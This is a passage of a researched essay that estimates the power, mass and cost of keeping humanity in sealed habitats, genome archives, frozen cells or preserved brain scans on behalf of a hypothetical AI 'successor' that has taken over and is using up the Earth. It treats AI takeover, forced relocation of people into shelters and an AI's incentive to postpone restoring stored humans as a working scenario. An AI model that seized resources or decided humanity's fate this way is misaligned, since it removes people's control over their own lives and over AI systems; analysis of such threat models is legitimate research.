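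All the power a habitat uses ends up as heat. In space, a radiator panel at room temperature sheds about 400 watts per square metre, so a person who uses 10 kW needs 25 square metres of panel. Moving the heat to the panels can take more power than the crop lamps. NASA's test chamber had 38 kW of lamps and 80 kW of fans installed for 20 square metres of crops. Meyer (2023), in *Electrical Requirements for a Spectrum of Multi-Stage Space Farms*, estimated the power needs of a settlement of 100 people from the specifications of commercial pumps, fans and lamps. The worst-case totals run from 1 kW per person for a very early settlement to 117 kW per person for one that grows a surplus, and moving liquids and gases takes most of the power in most scenarios. Meyer's lamps never switch off, so the upper figure is probably far more than a carefully designed settlement would need.

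A shelter would be harder to cool on a heated Earth. If a successor let the surface reach 330°C, the shelter would have to pump its heat out into much hotter surroundings. Even a perfect heat pump would need slightly more than one joule of work for each joule of heat it removed, and a realistic one might need two, which would triple the power needed per person.

### What closed habitats have achieved

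The best-known attempt is Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. According to Ellery, its generators supplied 700 kW on average, or nearly 90 kW per person, in addition to the sunlight. A small rainforest, savanna, desert, marsh and ocean took up much of the building. The crew still had to restrict their calories and spent most of their time producing food. Oxygen and carbon dioxide levels also fluctuated so much that people occasionally had to intervene.

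Later habitats were much smaller and worked better. Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing housed four people at a time for 370 days, with crew changes after 60 and 260 days. It has 160 square metres of floor and 500 cubic metres of volume, according to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems* reports that the Chinese programme supplied a crew of four with air, water and nutritious food for a year. Wheeler describes an earlier test there in which 69 square metres of crops provided three people with all their air and water and 55 percent of their food. At that rate, a full diet would take about 42 square metres of crops per person, which is close to Wheeler's estimate.

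The International Space Station is less self-sufficient. It recycles about 98 percent of its water but imports all its regular food, in eight or nine deliveries a year. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that a reactor that recovered oxygen from carbon dioxide used to recycle about half of the gas, until its catalyst became contaminated. The station now vents its carbon dioxide into space. NASA gives the station's power as 75 to 90 kW, while Boeing's *International Space Station* gives it as 120 kW. That is 11 to 17 kW for each member of the usual crew of seven, including power for the laboratories.

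Nobody has been born and grown up in a closed habitat, and no crew has stayed in one for even a tenth of a lifetime. Ellery attributes the difficulty to artificial systems lacking the biosphere's huge reserves of air and water, so small imbalances matter much sooner. A successor could watch and adjust a habitat far more closely than its human builders can, but nobody knows how much spare equipment it would need to run one safely for thousands of years.

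### Mass per person

The space station has a mass of 420 tonnes and a pressurised volume of 1,005 cubic metres, according to NASA. With the same mass per cubic metre, Lunar Palace 1's 125 cubic metres per person would have a mass of 52 tonnes, of which only 150 kilograms would be air.

The station orbits within the Earth's magnetic field, which deflects part of the radiation from space. A habitat further out needs a thick shield. About 10 tonnes of air sit above each square metre of the Earth's surface, and walls with the same mass per square metre would give similar protection.

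Larger habitats need less shielding per person because they have less wall for each person inside. A sphere for four people, with the same volume per person as Lunar Palace, would need 760 tonnes of shielding per person. A sphere for 10,000 people would need 56 tonnes per person, and one for a million would need 12 tonnes. Four metres of rock above an underground shelter gives the same protection.

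More generous habitats are much heavier. Suppose each person has 1,000 square metres of parkland on the inside of a rotating steel cylinder, with 10 tonnes of material under each square metre. A cylinder with a radius of 250 metres would have to turn about twice a minute to imitate the Earth's gravity.

| Component | Tonnes per person |
|---|---|
| Soil, one metre deep | 1,500 |
| Water, as much per person as in Biosphere 2 | 750 |
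| Steel cylinder | 1,300 |
| Air | 150 |
| Rock, to complete the shield | 6,300 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The rock would sit in a separate, non-rotating jacket, so the steel wouldn't have to support it. The cylinder's end walls would add perhaps a quarter to the total.

Not every planet or moon has the right materials. Ellery points out that carbon and nitrogen are scarce on the Moon, although oxygen is plentiful in its rocks. A successor that was using up the Earth would have plenty of carbon and nitrogen. The air for eight billion people at this standard would be about 0.02 percent of the Earth's atmosphere.

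Leaks matter more over long periods. Biosphere 2 lost about 10 percent of its air a year. If the cylinders leaked that fast, they would lose the equivalent of the Earth's atmosphere every 43,000 years. Larger habitats should lose a smaller share of their air each year, but a successor keeping people for millions of years would need much better seals or a steady supply of nitrogen.

### A bare and a comfortable standard

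The bare standard here gives each person the space of Lunar Palace 1 and food from microbes, in habitats of about 10,000 people. It allows 2,000 watts per person: 1,300 for food, 250 for removing carbon dioxide, and 450 for water, fans, lighting and everything else.

The comfortable standard is the parkland cylinder, with food from crops. It includes 10 kW to match energy use in a present-day industrial society and 10 kW to grow food at 1 percent efficiency. Lighting the parkland half as brightly as Wheeler's crops would take about 60 kW, and moving air, water and heat would take another 20 kW. The total is 100 kW, slightly more than Biosphere 2's electricity use per person.

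| | Bare | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Power for one person | 2 kW | 100 kW |
| Power for eight billion | 16 TW | 800 TW |
| Fraction of the Sun's output, with collectors one-third efficient | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Mass for one person | 100 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| Mass for eight billion | 8 × 10¹⁴ kg | 8 × 10¹⁶ kg |
| Fraction of Mercury's mass | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fraction of the Earth's mass | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

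Either standard could be several times too high or too low, but that would hardly affect the comparison with planets. Together, the bare habitats would have the mass of an asteroid 9 kilometres across, and the comfortable ones would have the mass of an asteroid about 42 kilometres across. Leaving the Earth in place sets aside 750 billion tonnes per person, 75 million times as much as the comfortable standard. The comfortable habitats would also use about one-seventieth of the sunlight the Earth receives.

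Habitats compare less favourably with leaving people outdoors at the start, when a successor has only today's industry. The bare standard requires 16 TW, more than four-fifths of the world's energy supply. Making 50 tonnes of equipment per person, at roughly the 20 million joules per kilogram needed for steel, would take 13 years of that supply. People who stay outdoors need neither this power nor this equipment. A successor in a hurry to use the Earth would have to build the habitats while its power was scarcest, and it could lose more through the delay than it used on the habitats. Once it had a complete swarm around the Sun, it could make the equipment with about 20 microseconds of the Sun's output.

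Moving everyone into space would take a small part of the total energy needed. Lifting eight billion bodies off the Earth takes 3.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, or about three weeks of the world's present energy supply, although including the vehicles would multiply that several times.

### If the population grows

If the population grew by 1 percent a year, the Sun's entire output could support it for about 3,000 years at the bare standard and 2,600 at the comfortable one, compared with 3,400 if people needed energy only for food. Cutting everyone's power use by a factor of fifty would delay the limit by only four centuries. Rock would run out before sunlight did, because comfortable habitats would use up the mass of the Earth in about 1,800 years.

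Even all the stars that signals from Earth could ever reach would support only about 5,000 more years of population growth, and most of them are billions of light years away. A population growing at a fixed percentage rate eventually outgrows any expansion through space, because the volume within reach increases at most with the cube of time.

Better medicine could make this more pressing. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if nobody died, the population would grow by 1.6 percent a year.

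Any limit a successor set on population could still be generous. The sunlight Earth now receives could support almost 600 billion people at the comfortable standard. The successor could also fix the total budget and let people decide how to divide it. The 800 TW that supports eight billion people at the comfortable standard could support 400 billion at the bare standard. At 1 percent annual growth, the population would rise from eight billion to 400 billion in less than 400 years, so the comfortable standard might not last long without some agreement about births.

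### What people would lose

Wild nature would be the largest loss. Biosphere 2 had 3,800 species, while biologists have described around two million on Earth and expect to find many more. A successor could keep some of the other species in larger habitats. But forests and oceans need more area and depth than even the comfortable standard provides, so keeping the whole biosphere in enclosures would mean building something close to a second Earth.

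People would also lose particular places. A habitat could contain a good copy of a valley or an old city, but the copy might be worth very little to someone whose family has lived and been buried in the original for centuries.

Many people would presumably refuse to go. Greenblatt's estimates of deaths after an AI takeover count a person as dead if an AI turns them into an emulation and they would not accept this on reflection. People whom an AI forced into a shelter would usually count as survivors by the same standard, even though they had lost their homes.

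Letting people refuse to move into habitats could take a lot of resources. The Earth takes up the same sunlight and matter whether eight billion people live on it or a few thousand, so if a successor left the planet alone for those who stayed, moving everyone else would free up almost nothing. The successor could instead enclose the places where those people lived and use the rest of the planet, but that would put them in the kind of habitat they had refused.

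## Storing genomes and living cells

The least resource-intensive way for a successor to keep any part of humanity is to store the information for making new people. The genomes of everyone alive would fit in a small building on existing storage media. Growing adults from them would take far more energy than storing them, and none of those adults would be the same people who are alive today. As before, figures without a source are new calculations or standard round values.

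### The size of a genome

One set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the letters in which DNA is written. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the set takes up 0.78 gigabytes (GB). People inherit one set from each parent, which makes a full genome 1.55 GB. Eight billion genomes would take up 12.4 exabytes (EB), or 12.4 billion gigabytes.

A single genome can hardly be compressed below two bits per letter, according to *Data compression for sequencing data*, but any two people's genomes are more than 99 percent the same. An archive can therefore store one reference genome in full and only the differences for everyone else. Researchers used this method to compress James Watson's genome to about 4 megabytes (MB). At that size, eight billion genomes would take up 32 petabytes (PB), about 1/390 of the space needed to store them all in full.

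Many of the differences are also shared, because people inherit long stretches of DNA from common ancestors. *Highly efficient genotype compression leveraging genealogical relatedness* uses this to store data on 200,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a medical research project, in 27 GB. That is 135 kilobytes each, or 1.1 PB for everyone alive. But these files cover only variants on the 22 numbered chromosomes, not the X or Y. *AGC* (Deorowicz, Danek and Li, 2023) compresses complete assembled genomes by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If that factor is relative to one byte per letter, a person's two sets of chromosomes would take 6 to 62 MB.

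A successor might store each genome in full instead of recording only its differences from a shared reference. Full genomes are already cheap to store, and an error in the reference would damage everyone's record at once.

### Tape, glass and DNA

Large archives today mostly use magnetic tape. Bodoh's *Offline Archive Media Trade Study* (2025), written for the US Geological Survey, prices LTO-9 tape at $5 per terabyte (TB), with 18 TB on each cartridge. One copy of everyone's full genome would fill 690,000 cartridges and cost $62 million, less than a cent per person. Reading the DNA would cost much more. Sequencing a genome cost $1,000 in 2014, according to *On-Demand Indexing for Referential Compression of DNA Sequences*, and even at a tenth of that price, sequencing eight billion people would cost $800 billion.

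Tape drives usually become obsolete before the tape fails. Bodoh treats ten years as the longest anyone would keep using one type of tape, so the archive's owner would have to copy everything about once a decade. HPE, which sells tape, offers up to 30 years of archival life, and the manufacturer Fujifilm reports at least 50 years of stable magnetic signal. Fujifilm's figure comes from accelerated ageing, which means extrapolating from how fast samples decay in harsher conditions than normal, usually hotter ones.

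Glass needs less maintenance. In *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, Allison, Anderson and colleagues use very short laser pulses to write 4.8 TB inside a piece of glass 120 millimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. Storing everyone's full genomes would take 2.6 million pieces, weighing 160 tonnes in total, while the bare habitats described earlier need 100 tonnes per person. At 10.1 nanojoules per bit, writing one genome takes 125 joules, which a human body burns in little more than a second, although the equipment around the laser would use more. Writing is slow, however. At the 65.9 megabits per second given in Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026), 48,000 machines would need a year to write everyone's genomes.

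Allison and colleagues' ageing tests suggest that the data would last over 10,000 years. According to Nature Asia, this estimate is for glass kept at 290°C, so the data should last longer at room temperature, but the estimate excludes mechanical stress and chemical corrosion.

Researchers claim even longer lifetimes for other media. University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on 'everlasting' memory crystal* (2024) describes a crystal, similar to fused quartz, that already holds a human genome in a salt cave in Austria. The largest version can store 360 TB, supposedly for billions of years. In *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013), de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues aimed for between a million and a billion years, and judged from tests at raised temperatures that their material would last well over that. Nobody can check such figures directly,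 and some shorter estimates have proved far too high. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, cites studies of CD-ROMs that were supposed to last for decades, or even 75 to 100 years, but often failed after two to five years.

Synthetic DNA is by far the densest medium. A machine translates the data into DNA letters and makes short strands with that sequence, which a sequencer can later read. Gimpel, Remschak and colleagues demonstrated 43 EB per gram and calculated that 117 EB per gram is feasible (*Comparison of state-of-the-art error-correction coding for sequence-based DNA data storage*, 2026). At 43 EB per gram, everyone's genomes would fit in 0.3 grams of DNA. But such densities can come from tests on very small files. Organick, Chen and colleagues reached 17 EB per gram with files no larger than 18 kilobytes (*Probing the physical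 limits of reliable DNA data retrieval*, 2020). Making the strands is still orders of magnitude too expensive, according to Thomas Heinis, a computer scientist quoted in Live Science's *This new DNA storage system can fit 10 billion songs*.

Unprotected DNA has a half-life of months to a few years in ordinary conditions, according to *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage*. It lasts much longer when sealed inside silica particles. Matange, Tuck and Keung (2021), in *DNA stability*, report estimates of 20 to 90 years at room temperature, 2,000 years at 9.4°C and over two million years at −18°C. These are extrapolations from samples kept at 60 to 70°C, and Matange and colleagues warn that they could be wrong if some slow form of damage doesn't depend on temperature as the models assume. DNA makes up at most 3.4 percent of the particles' weight, so everyone's genomes would weigh about 9 grams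 in this form.

### Frozen cells and embryos

A successor could also freeze cells or embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, which stops nearly all chemical decay. Babies have been born from embryos frozen for about thirty years. Background radiation probably limits how long frozen cells would last, because they can't repair the damage it does. At about a milligray a year, they would take several thousand years to absorb the few grays that kill most cells. Shielding would extend that time, but it can't block radiation from the potassium and carbon inside the cells.

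A large laboratory freezer holds roughly 40,000 vials and boils off about 10 litres of liquid nitrogen a day. One vial for each living person would fill 200,000 freezers, and replacing the nitrogen would take around 70 megawatts, or 0.01 watts per person. A successor with spacecraft could avoid this power use by storing the vials in permanently shaded craters at the Moon's poles, some of which are colder than liquid nitrogen.

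| Medium | One copy for eight billion people | Estimated lifetime | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTO-9 tape | 690,000 cartridges, 140 tonnes | 30 to 50 years | Recopying every ten years or so |
| Laser-written glass | 2.6 million pieces, 160 tonnes | Over 10,000 years | Occasional checks |
| Southampton crystal | 34,000 of the largest size | Billions of years | Occasional checks |
| DNA in silica | 9 grams | 20 to 90 years at room temperature, over two million at −18°C | Cooling |
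| Frozen cells | Eight billion vials | Thousands of years | About 70 megawatts for nitrogen |

### Copies and error correction

All of these media lose or misread some data, and an archive can recover it by storing extra information. Organick and colleagues add 15 strands of DNA for every 100, calculated so that the file survives if any 15 of the 115 go missing. *Error-Corrected Eternal Lifetime Storage* (2025) traces errors in laser-written storage to unstable equipment and poorly resolved data points, and demonstrates a system that uses error correction to deal with them.

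A few wrong letters wouldn't matter much in a genome stored in full, because children are born with around 70 new mutations. LTO-9 tape has one uncorrected error per 10¹⁹ bits, according to Bodoh, which would mean about ten wrong bits in the genomes of all humanity.

Error correction can't recover an archive that has burned down, so a successor would need several copies and would have to keep checking them. Suppose there are three, and each has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a year. If the successor replaces lost copies every year, the chance of losing all three in any given year is one in a million. If it never replaces them, the chance that at least one survives a thousand years is about one in 8,000.

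This assumes that the copies fail independently, and Baker and colleagues stress that real ones often don't. In one of their examples, a data centre was destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup across the river took over correctly, but eventually stopped because staff couldn't reach it through the chaos in the streets. If some disaster has a one in 10,000 chance each year of destroying every site, the archive will last about 10,000 years on average, however many copies there are. A successor could protect the copies from most accidents by spreading them across the Solar System, but it could still change its mind about keeping them.

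Recopying DNA regularly is better than starting with a huge stock of copies. Matange and colleagues give a breakage rate for fossil DNA of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per letter per year. At that rate, the chance that a strand of *L* letters stays whole for *t* years is e^(−5.5 × 10⁻⁶ × *L* × *t*). For strands of 150 letters, that is 44 percent after 1,000 years and 0.03 percent after 10,000. Organick and colleagues' code tolerates the loss of 13 percent of the strands. With that tolerance, four copies of each strand are enough for 1,000 years, but 10,000 years would take nearly 8,000 copies. Recopying every thousand years avoids the need for such a large stock, but somebody has to be there to do it.

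The finder must also know how to read the data. Baker and colleagues list obsolete reading equipment and lost context among the main threats to long-term archives. The Southampton crystal has diagrams of the four DNA letters, the double helix and a chromosome for finders who share no language with us. A successor that kept its own archive could simply maintain the instructions for reading it.

### From a genome to an adult

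Nobody can yet make a human from genetic data alone. The University of Southampton's *Preserving DNA in everlasting memory crystals* describes how someone who finds a crystal might put the stored genome into a living donor cell whose own genome has been removed. Craig Venter's team did something similar with a bacterium in 2010, but that genome had only about a million letters, while a full human genome has 6.2 billion. A list of letters also leaves out the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active, and an embryo can't develop properly without some of them.

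Frozen embryos avoid both problems. Frozen body cells avoid the first, since a laboratory can move a cell's nucleus into an egg. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned this way, two healthy babies from 79 embryos placed in surrogate mothers. With no women left to carry it, a human embryo would need an artificial womb. In 2017, researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in bags of fluid for up to four weeks, but this replaces only the last part of a pregnancy. A successor far more capable than humanity could presumably solve these problems, but it might have to do so with no living people to learn from.

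Each child would then need about twenty years of food, air, shelter and care. At the bare standard of 2 kilowatts per person, this would take 1.3 × 10¹² joules, or ten billion times the energy needed to write the genome into glass. Raising eight billion children at once would take 10²² joules, which the Sun emits in 26 microseconds. The comfortable standard would take fifty times as much energy.

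These figures leave out care. A machine that drew a kilowatt continuously for each child would increase the total by half. It would also have to parent well, since children in Romanian orphanages who were fed but got very little attention suffered lasting harm.

Storing genomes saves energy only if the successor leaves them in storage for more than about twenty years, because it must then raise the people it restores from birth to adulthood. Over a thousand years, storage would save about 98 percent of the energy needed to keep everyone alive. If the successor never restored anyone, it would save almost all of that energy, which gives it a reason to keep postponing the restoration.

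### How few genomes would be enough

A successor that only wanted a varied human population would need far fewer than eight billion genomes. Geneticists often measure variety as the chance that two randomly picked copies of a stretch of DNA from the population differ. A random sample of *N* people keeps, on average, 1 − 1/(2*N*) of this variety, so 10 people keep 95 percent and 50 keep 99 percent.

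Capturing rare variants takes a larger sample. A variant found on a fraction *p* of chromosomes turns up at least once among *N* people with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(2*N*). If a variant is on one chromosome in a thousand, a sample of 500 people has a 63 percent chance of including it, and a sample of 5,000 almost certainly will. The full genomes of 10,000 people would fit on a single LTO-9 cartridge. The people sampled should come from all over the world, and especially from Africa, where human genetic variety is greatest. The Southampton crystal's three billion letters cover only one set of chromosomes, so anyone made from it alone would have two identical copies of nearly every gene, including any harmful ones.

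Raising 10,000 children at the bare standard takes 20 megawatts. If the population then grew by 1 percent a year, it would reach eight billion after about 1,400 years. A small founding group normally loses genetic variety by chance in each generation, but the successor could prevent most of this loss by adding more people from the archive.

### What would be lost

Everyone now alive would still die even if their genomes were stored. Identical twins start with almost the same genome and are two different people, so a person grown from someone's stored genome would be at most a much younger twin. Memories aren't in the genome, personality is only partly inherited, and the new person would grow up in a very different world. Keeping particular people would mean keeping their brains or brain scans, and a scan takes up far more data than a genome.

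The successor could store books, films and recordings of every language along with the genomes. But the first children would have no parents or grandparents to teach them these languages. They would have to learn from recordings and machines, and nobody could tell them from experience what living in a human society had been like.

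## Storing preserved brains and brain scans

Preserved brains and brain scans, unlike stored genomes, might keep particular people. Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories depend mainly on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. Those connections don't vanish when the heart stops. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient wakes up with the same memories and personality. A good enough record of the brain's structure might therefore make it possible to bring someone back, though nobody has done it.

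Keeping such an archive costs very little, but preserving a brain costs tens of thousands of dollars in 2026 and scanning one costs billions. As before, figures without a source are new calculations or standard round values.

### How preservation works

Cryonics, storing people at very low temperatures after legal death, dates from the 1960s. Its founder, Robert Ettinger, knew that single cells could survive freezing in diluted glycerine, and thought that preserving whole bodies was largely a matter of scale. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, he expected cryonics might become standard care for the dying within five years. Some sixty years later, cryonics organisations have stored only several hundred people.

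The main obstacle was ice, which crushes and dries out cells as it forms. Modern cryonics replaces the blood and much of the brain's water with cryoprotectants, chemicals that work like antifreeze. With enough of them, the brain vitrifies as it cools, turning into a glass without forming crystals. It then goes into liquid nitrogen. *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap, describes the remaining difficulties. The cryoprotectants have to reach the whole brain, they are toxic at the strengths needed, and cooling and rewarming have to be fast enough to avoid ice.

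Chemical fixation uses formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde to link neighbouring proteins together. A fixed brain keeps its shape very well, but the links alter its molecules, so warming it would not revive the person. That would take either extremely fine repair or scanning and emulating the brain. A fixed brain can stay in preservative fluid above freezing, or technicians can add cryoprotectants and cool it, which is called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation.

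### Tests on animal and human brains

Vitrification without fixation has worked better on small samples than on whole brains. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, reports that thin slices of rat hippocampus soaked in a vitrification solution looked essentially as good as untreated tissue. In rabbit brains that received a similar solution through their blood vessels, the cells shrank so much that the images were hard to interpret. A likely reason is that the blood-brain barrier lets water out more easily than it lets cryoprotectants in.

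The Alcor Podcast's *Landmark Brain Preservation Research* presents recent work by the cryobiologist Greg Fahy as some of the first direct evidence that whole mammalian brains can vitrify with their fine structure intact. Alcor sells cryonics, so it has an interest in the result. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes samples from a human brain that had spent four years in liquid nitrogen. The patient had been short of oxygen for two days before death, and the brain was then kept cold for three hours before receiving cryoprotectant. The tissue had shrunk severely but had no obvious ice damage, and researchers could still identify synapses and some intact membranes. This is encouraging given the brain's poor condition before preservation, but it doesn't establish that someone could trace every connection.

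The evidence for fixation is stronger. Between 2015 and 2018, Ken Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation watched researchers preserve a rabbit brain and a pig brain by the aldehyde method, then checked samples from both with an electron microscope. Future Timeline (2026) reports that neurons, synapses and membranes survived in fine detail in newer pig experiments by the company Nectome, which adapted the method for use after a physician-assisted death.

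According to *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), the team had to start washing out the pigs' blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. After that, clots block some vessels, and the fixative can't reach the tissue those vessels supply. Few people die with a surgical team present, so most human brains would be in much worse condition than the pigs' when preservation began.

### What people can buy in 2026

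Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical fixation at $45,000. Most of that pays for getting technicians quickly to a body anywhere in the continental United States. Preserving the whole body costs $100,000, and people who sign up pay no annual fee. Tomorrow.bio sells cryopreservation after legal death.

Nectome wants to avoid the delay by scheduling the procedure. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) describes the company's plan to work under Oregon's assisted dying law, which lets terminally ill adults obtain a prescription to end their lives. Ethicists quoted there worry about consent, and about attaching a commercial service to a law meant for something else. In *Less Dead*, the company says bodies preserved by its method are stable for hundreds of years in the cold, which is necessarily an extrapolation, and can tolerate room temperature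 long enough for a funeral.

### Keeping brains cold

The large laboratory freezer described in the section on genomes boils off 10 litres of liquid nitrogen a day and could hold about 100 brains. At fifty cents a litre, each brain would need about $18 worth of nitrogen a year, and making that nitrogen would take about 3.5 watts of electricity. Eight billion brains would need 28 gigawatts, about 0.15 percent of the world's energy supply.

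One large store would be far more efficient, because heat leaks in only through the walls. At three litres per brain, including the container, eight billion brains would fill a cube 290 metres on each side. With a metre of ordinary insulation, about 3 megawatts of heat would leak in, and refrigerators would need about 40 megawatts to pump it out. That is 0.005 watts per brain, compared with 2,000 watts for a living person at the bare standard. Fixed brains might need no power if a successor buried them in permafrost, although a warming Earth would rule that out.

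Preserving all eight billion people at $45,000 each would cost $360 trillion, or three years of world output at roughly $120 trillion a year. A successor could do it for much less, since most of the price covers emergency travel. But preserving living people would end their lives. The successor could instead preserve people after they die naturally. With about 60 million deaths a year, this would cost $2.7 trillion annually at today's price, or a little over 2 percent of world output. The successor would still have to keep everyone else alive, so preservation would save it very little for several decades.

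### From a brain to a map

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. The synapse count is uncertain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain and a firmer estimate of 164 trillion for the neocortex alone.

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is only 20 to 30. Following them takes voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, about 10 nanometres across. The best MRI scanners for living people have voxels tens of thousands of times wider than that. Existing methods for mapping synapses therefore take a dead brain apart, in four steps:

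1. **Fix.** Technicians pump in aldehydes, as in preservation, and take the brain out of the skull.
2. **Slice or expand.** For electron microscopy, they stain the tissue with heavy metals and cut it into sections about 30 nanometres thick. For expansion microscopy, they embed thicker slices in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue 16-fold or more, until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses.
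3. **Image.** Microscopes photograph every section or block, and software lines up the pictures.
4. **Trace.** Software follows each neuron from picture to picture and marks its synapses, and people correct the mistakes.

Tracing software must follow an axon through 50,000 images per millimetre when the images are spaced 20 nanometres apart, and some axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. A single error can make the software assign everything beyond that point to the wrong cell.

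The largest piece of human brain imaged at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a whole brain. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but the first release included only 104 cells that people had fully checked.

### The cost of one scan

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that work in parallel. Zanichelli and colleagues expect each machine to average 100 to 200 million voxels a second after allowing for downtime. At the higher rate, 20 microscopes would take four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 microscope-years. They also cite a separate estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, which is consistent with a speed between 100 and 200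 million voxels a second.

The microscopes cost $0.5 million to $10 million each, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each lasts four years, 190,000 microscope-years would cost between $50 billion and $950 billion. At current rates of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, the same work would cost at least $1.7 trillion. The round figure of $100 billion per brain therefore assumes fairly cheap machines and large savings from scale. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons 2026) reaches the same figure for a first human wiring diagram by multiplying the expected cost of a mouse's by a thousand. Later human diagrams would cost tens of billions, because the microscopes would already exist.

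Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. LICONN, a recent version, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six and a half hours with a standard microscope. At that speed, a human brain would take almost 900,000 microscope-years. But another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times faster and costs at most $250,000. A machine with LICONN's resolution and ExA-SPIM's speed would need about 16,000 years, so finishing in one year would take 16,000 machines, at a total of $4 billion.

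Nobody has built that machine. ExA-SPIM achieved its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres, over ten times too coarse, and nobody has tried expansion on anything near the size of a human brain. But the $4 billion pays for microscopes that could later scan more brains. Spread over four years, the equipment would cost about $1 billion per brain, plus the cost of staff, chemicals and data storage.

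Tracing neurons is still expensive, though all of these estimates assume it costs almost nothing. Experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting the tracing of each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take 150 million people a year. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the labour for a large mouse neuron costs about $400, which would come to $34 trillion for 86 billion neurons. That is probably too high, since 69 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum and most of them are small. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, has sped up correction 84-fold on good images, and a further improvement of similar size would reduce the cost to a few billion dollars. Schons expects tracing to be almost fully automated within years.

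### Raw images and extracted data

Images of a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would take up 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10²¹ bytes) at 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel. All the world's digital storage in 2025, estimated at 16 zettabytes, would hold fewer than seven such brains. Compression can shrink electron microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons, which would reduce each brain to as little as 19 exabytes.

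The map is far smaller than the images. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so recording which two neurons a synapse connects takes about nine bytes. With a few more bytes for the synapse's strength and type, 16 bytes per synapse is a reasonable allowance. A map of 170 trillion synapses would then take 2.7 petabytes, about a millionth of the size of the raw images. If the true number is near the top of the range, the map would take 16 petabytes.

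Eight billion maps would take up 22 yottabytes (2.2 × 10²⁵ bytes), or perhaps 40 with twice as much detail per synapse. The first figure is nearly two million times the space needed for everyone's genomes. The maps would also be harder to compress, because people differ far more in their wiring than in their genomes.

| Data | One person | Eight billion people | Mass as DNA, at 43 exabytes per gram |
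|---|---|---|---|
| Full genome | 1.55 GB | 12.4 EB | 0.3 grams |
| Extracted brain map | 2.7 PB | 22 YB | 500 kg |
| Compressed images | 19 EB | 1.5 × 10²⁹ bytes | 3,500 tonnes |
| Raw images | 2.4 ZB | 1.9 × 10³¹ bytes | 450,000 tonnes |

These masses are for one copy without protective silica. Adding the silica would bring the maps to about 15 tonnes. Even the raw images would weigh much less than the 11 million tonnes of brains they came from.

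One person's brain scan would fill 150 tape cartridges of the kind available in 2026, and copying it to new tape every ten years would cost $13,500 each time. Keeping a scan this way is much more expensive than keeping a brain in liquid nitrogen, but the expense is still trivial compared with the cost of making the scan. Laser-written glass would avoid the copying and weigh about 35 kilograms per person.

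### Scanning everyone

| Archive | Making one | Making eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved brain, at 2026 prices | $45,000 | 3 years of world output |
| Scan by expansion microscopy, with machines not yet built | $4 billion | 270,000 years of world output |
| Scan by electron microscopy | $100 billion | 7 million years of world output |

Reusing the microscopes would cut the middle figure to about 70,000 years. No human economy could scan everyone by these methods, and a successor could do so only if machines built and ran the microscopes.

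If each light microscope and its computer drew 1 kilowatt, one scan would take 5 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to keep the same person alive at the bare standard for 8,000 years. Electron microscopes that drew 10 kilowatts each would use as much energy per scan as almost a million years of life support. With methods like these, a successor would save energy by scanning people only if it kept them in storage for a very long time.

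Scanning everyone's brain by light microscope would take 4 × 10²⁴ joules, which is about 6,700 years of the world's present energy supply but only a hundredth of a second of the Sun's output. To finish within a century, the successor would need 1.3 trillion microscopes. At half a tonne each, they would have nearly the same total mass as bare habitats for everyone.

Better machines could scan a brain with far less energy, because very little of the energy used now reaches the tissue. The rest goes into pumps, cooling, computers and handling. An electron microscope needs roughly a thousand electrons per voxel, at a few thousand volts. For a whole brain, that comes to about 600 million joules, or three and a half days of life support at the bare standard. A successor might never get close to that minimum, but the electron microscopes above use a hundred million times as much energy.

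Some steps would stay slow however many machines a successor built. Fixatives and stains have to diffuse through the tissue, and gels have to set and swell. One expansion method takes four to five days from fixation to the final image. A successor could process all 1.2 million cubic millimetres of a brain in parallel, but more equipment wouldn't get any of them done in an hour. Schons therefore doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up the software, and expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest. A successor that could design its own experiments and build its own laboratories would presumably need much less time.

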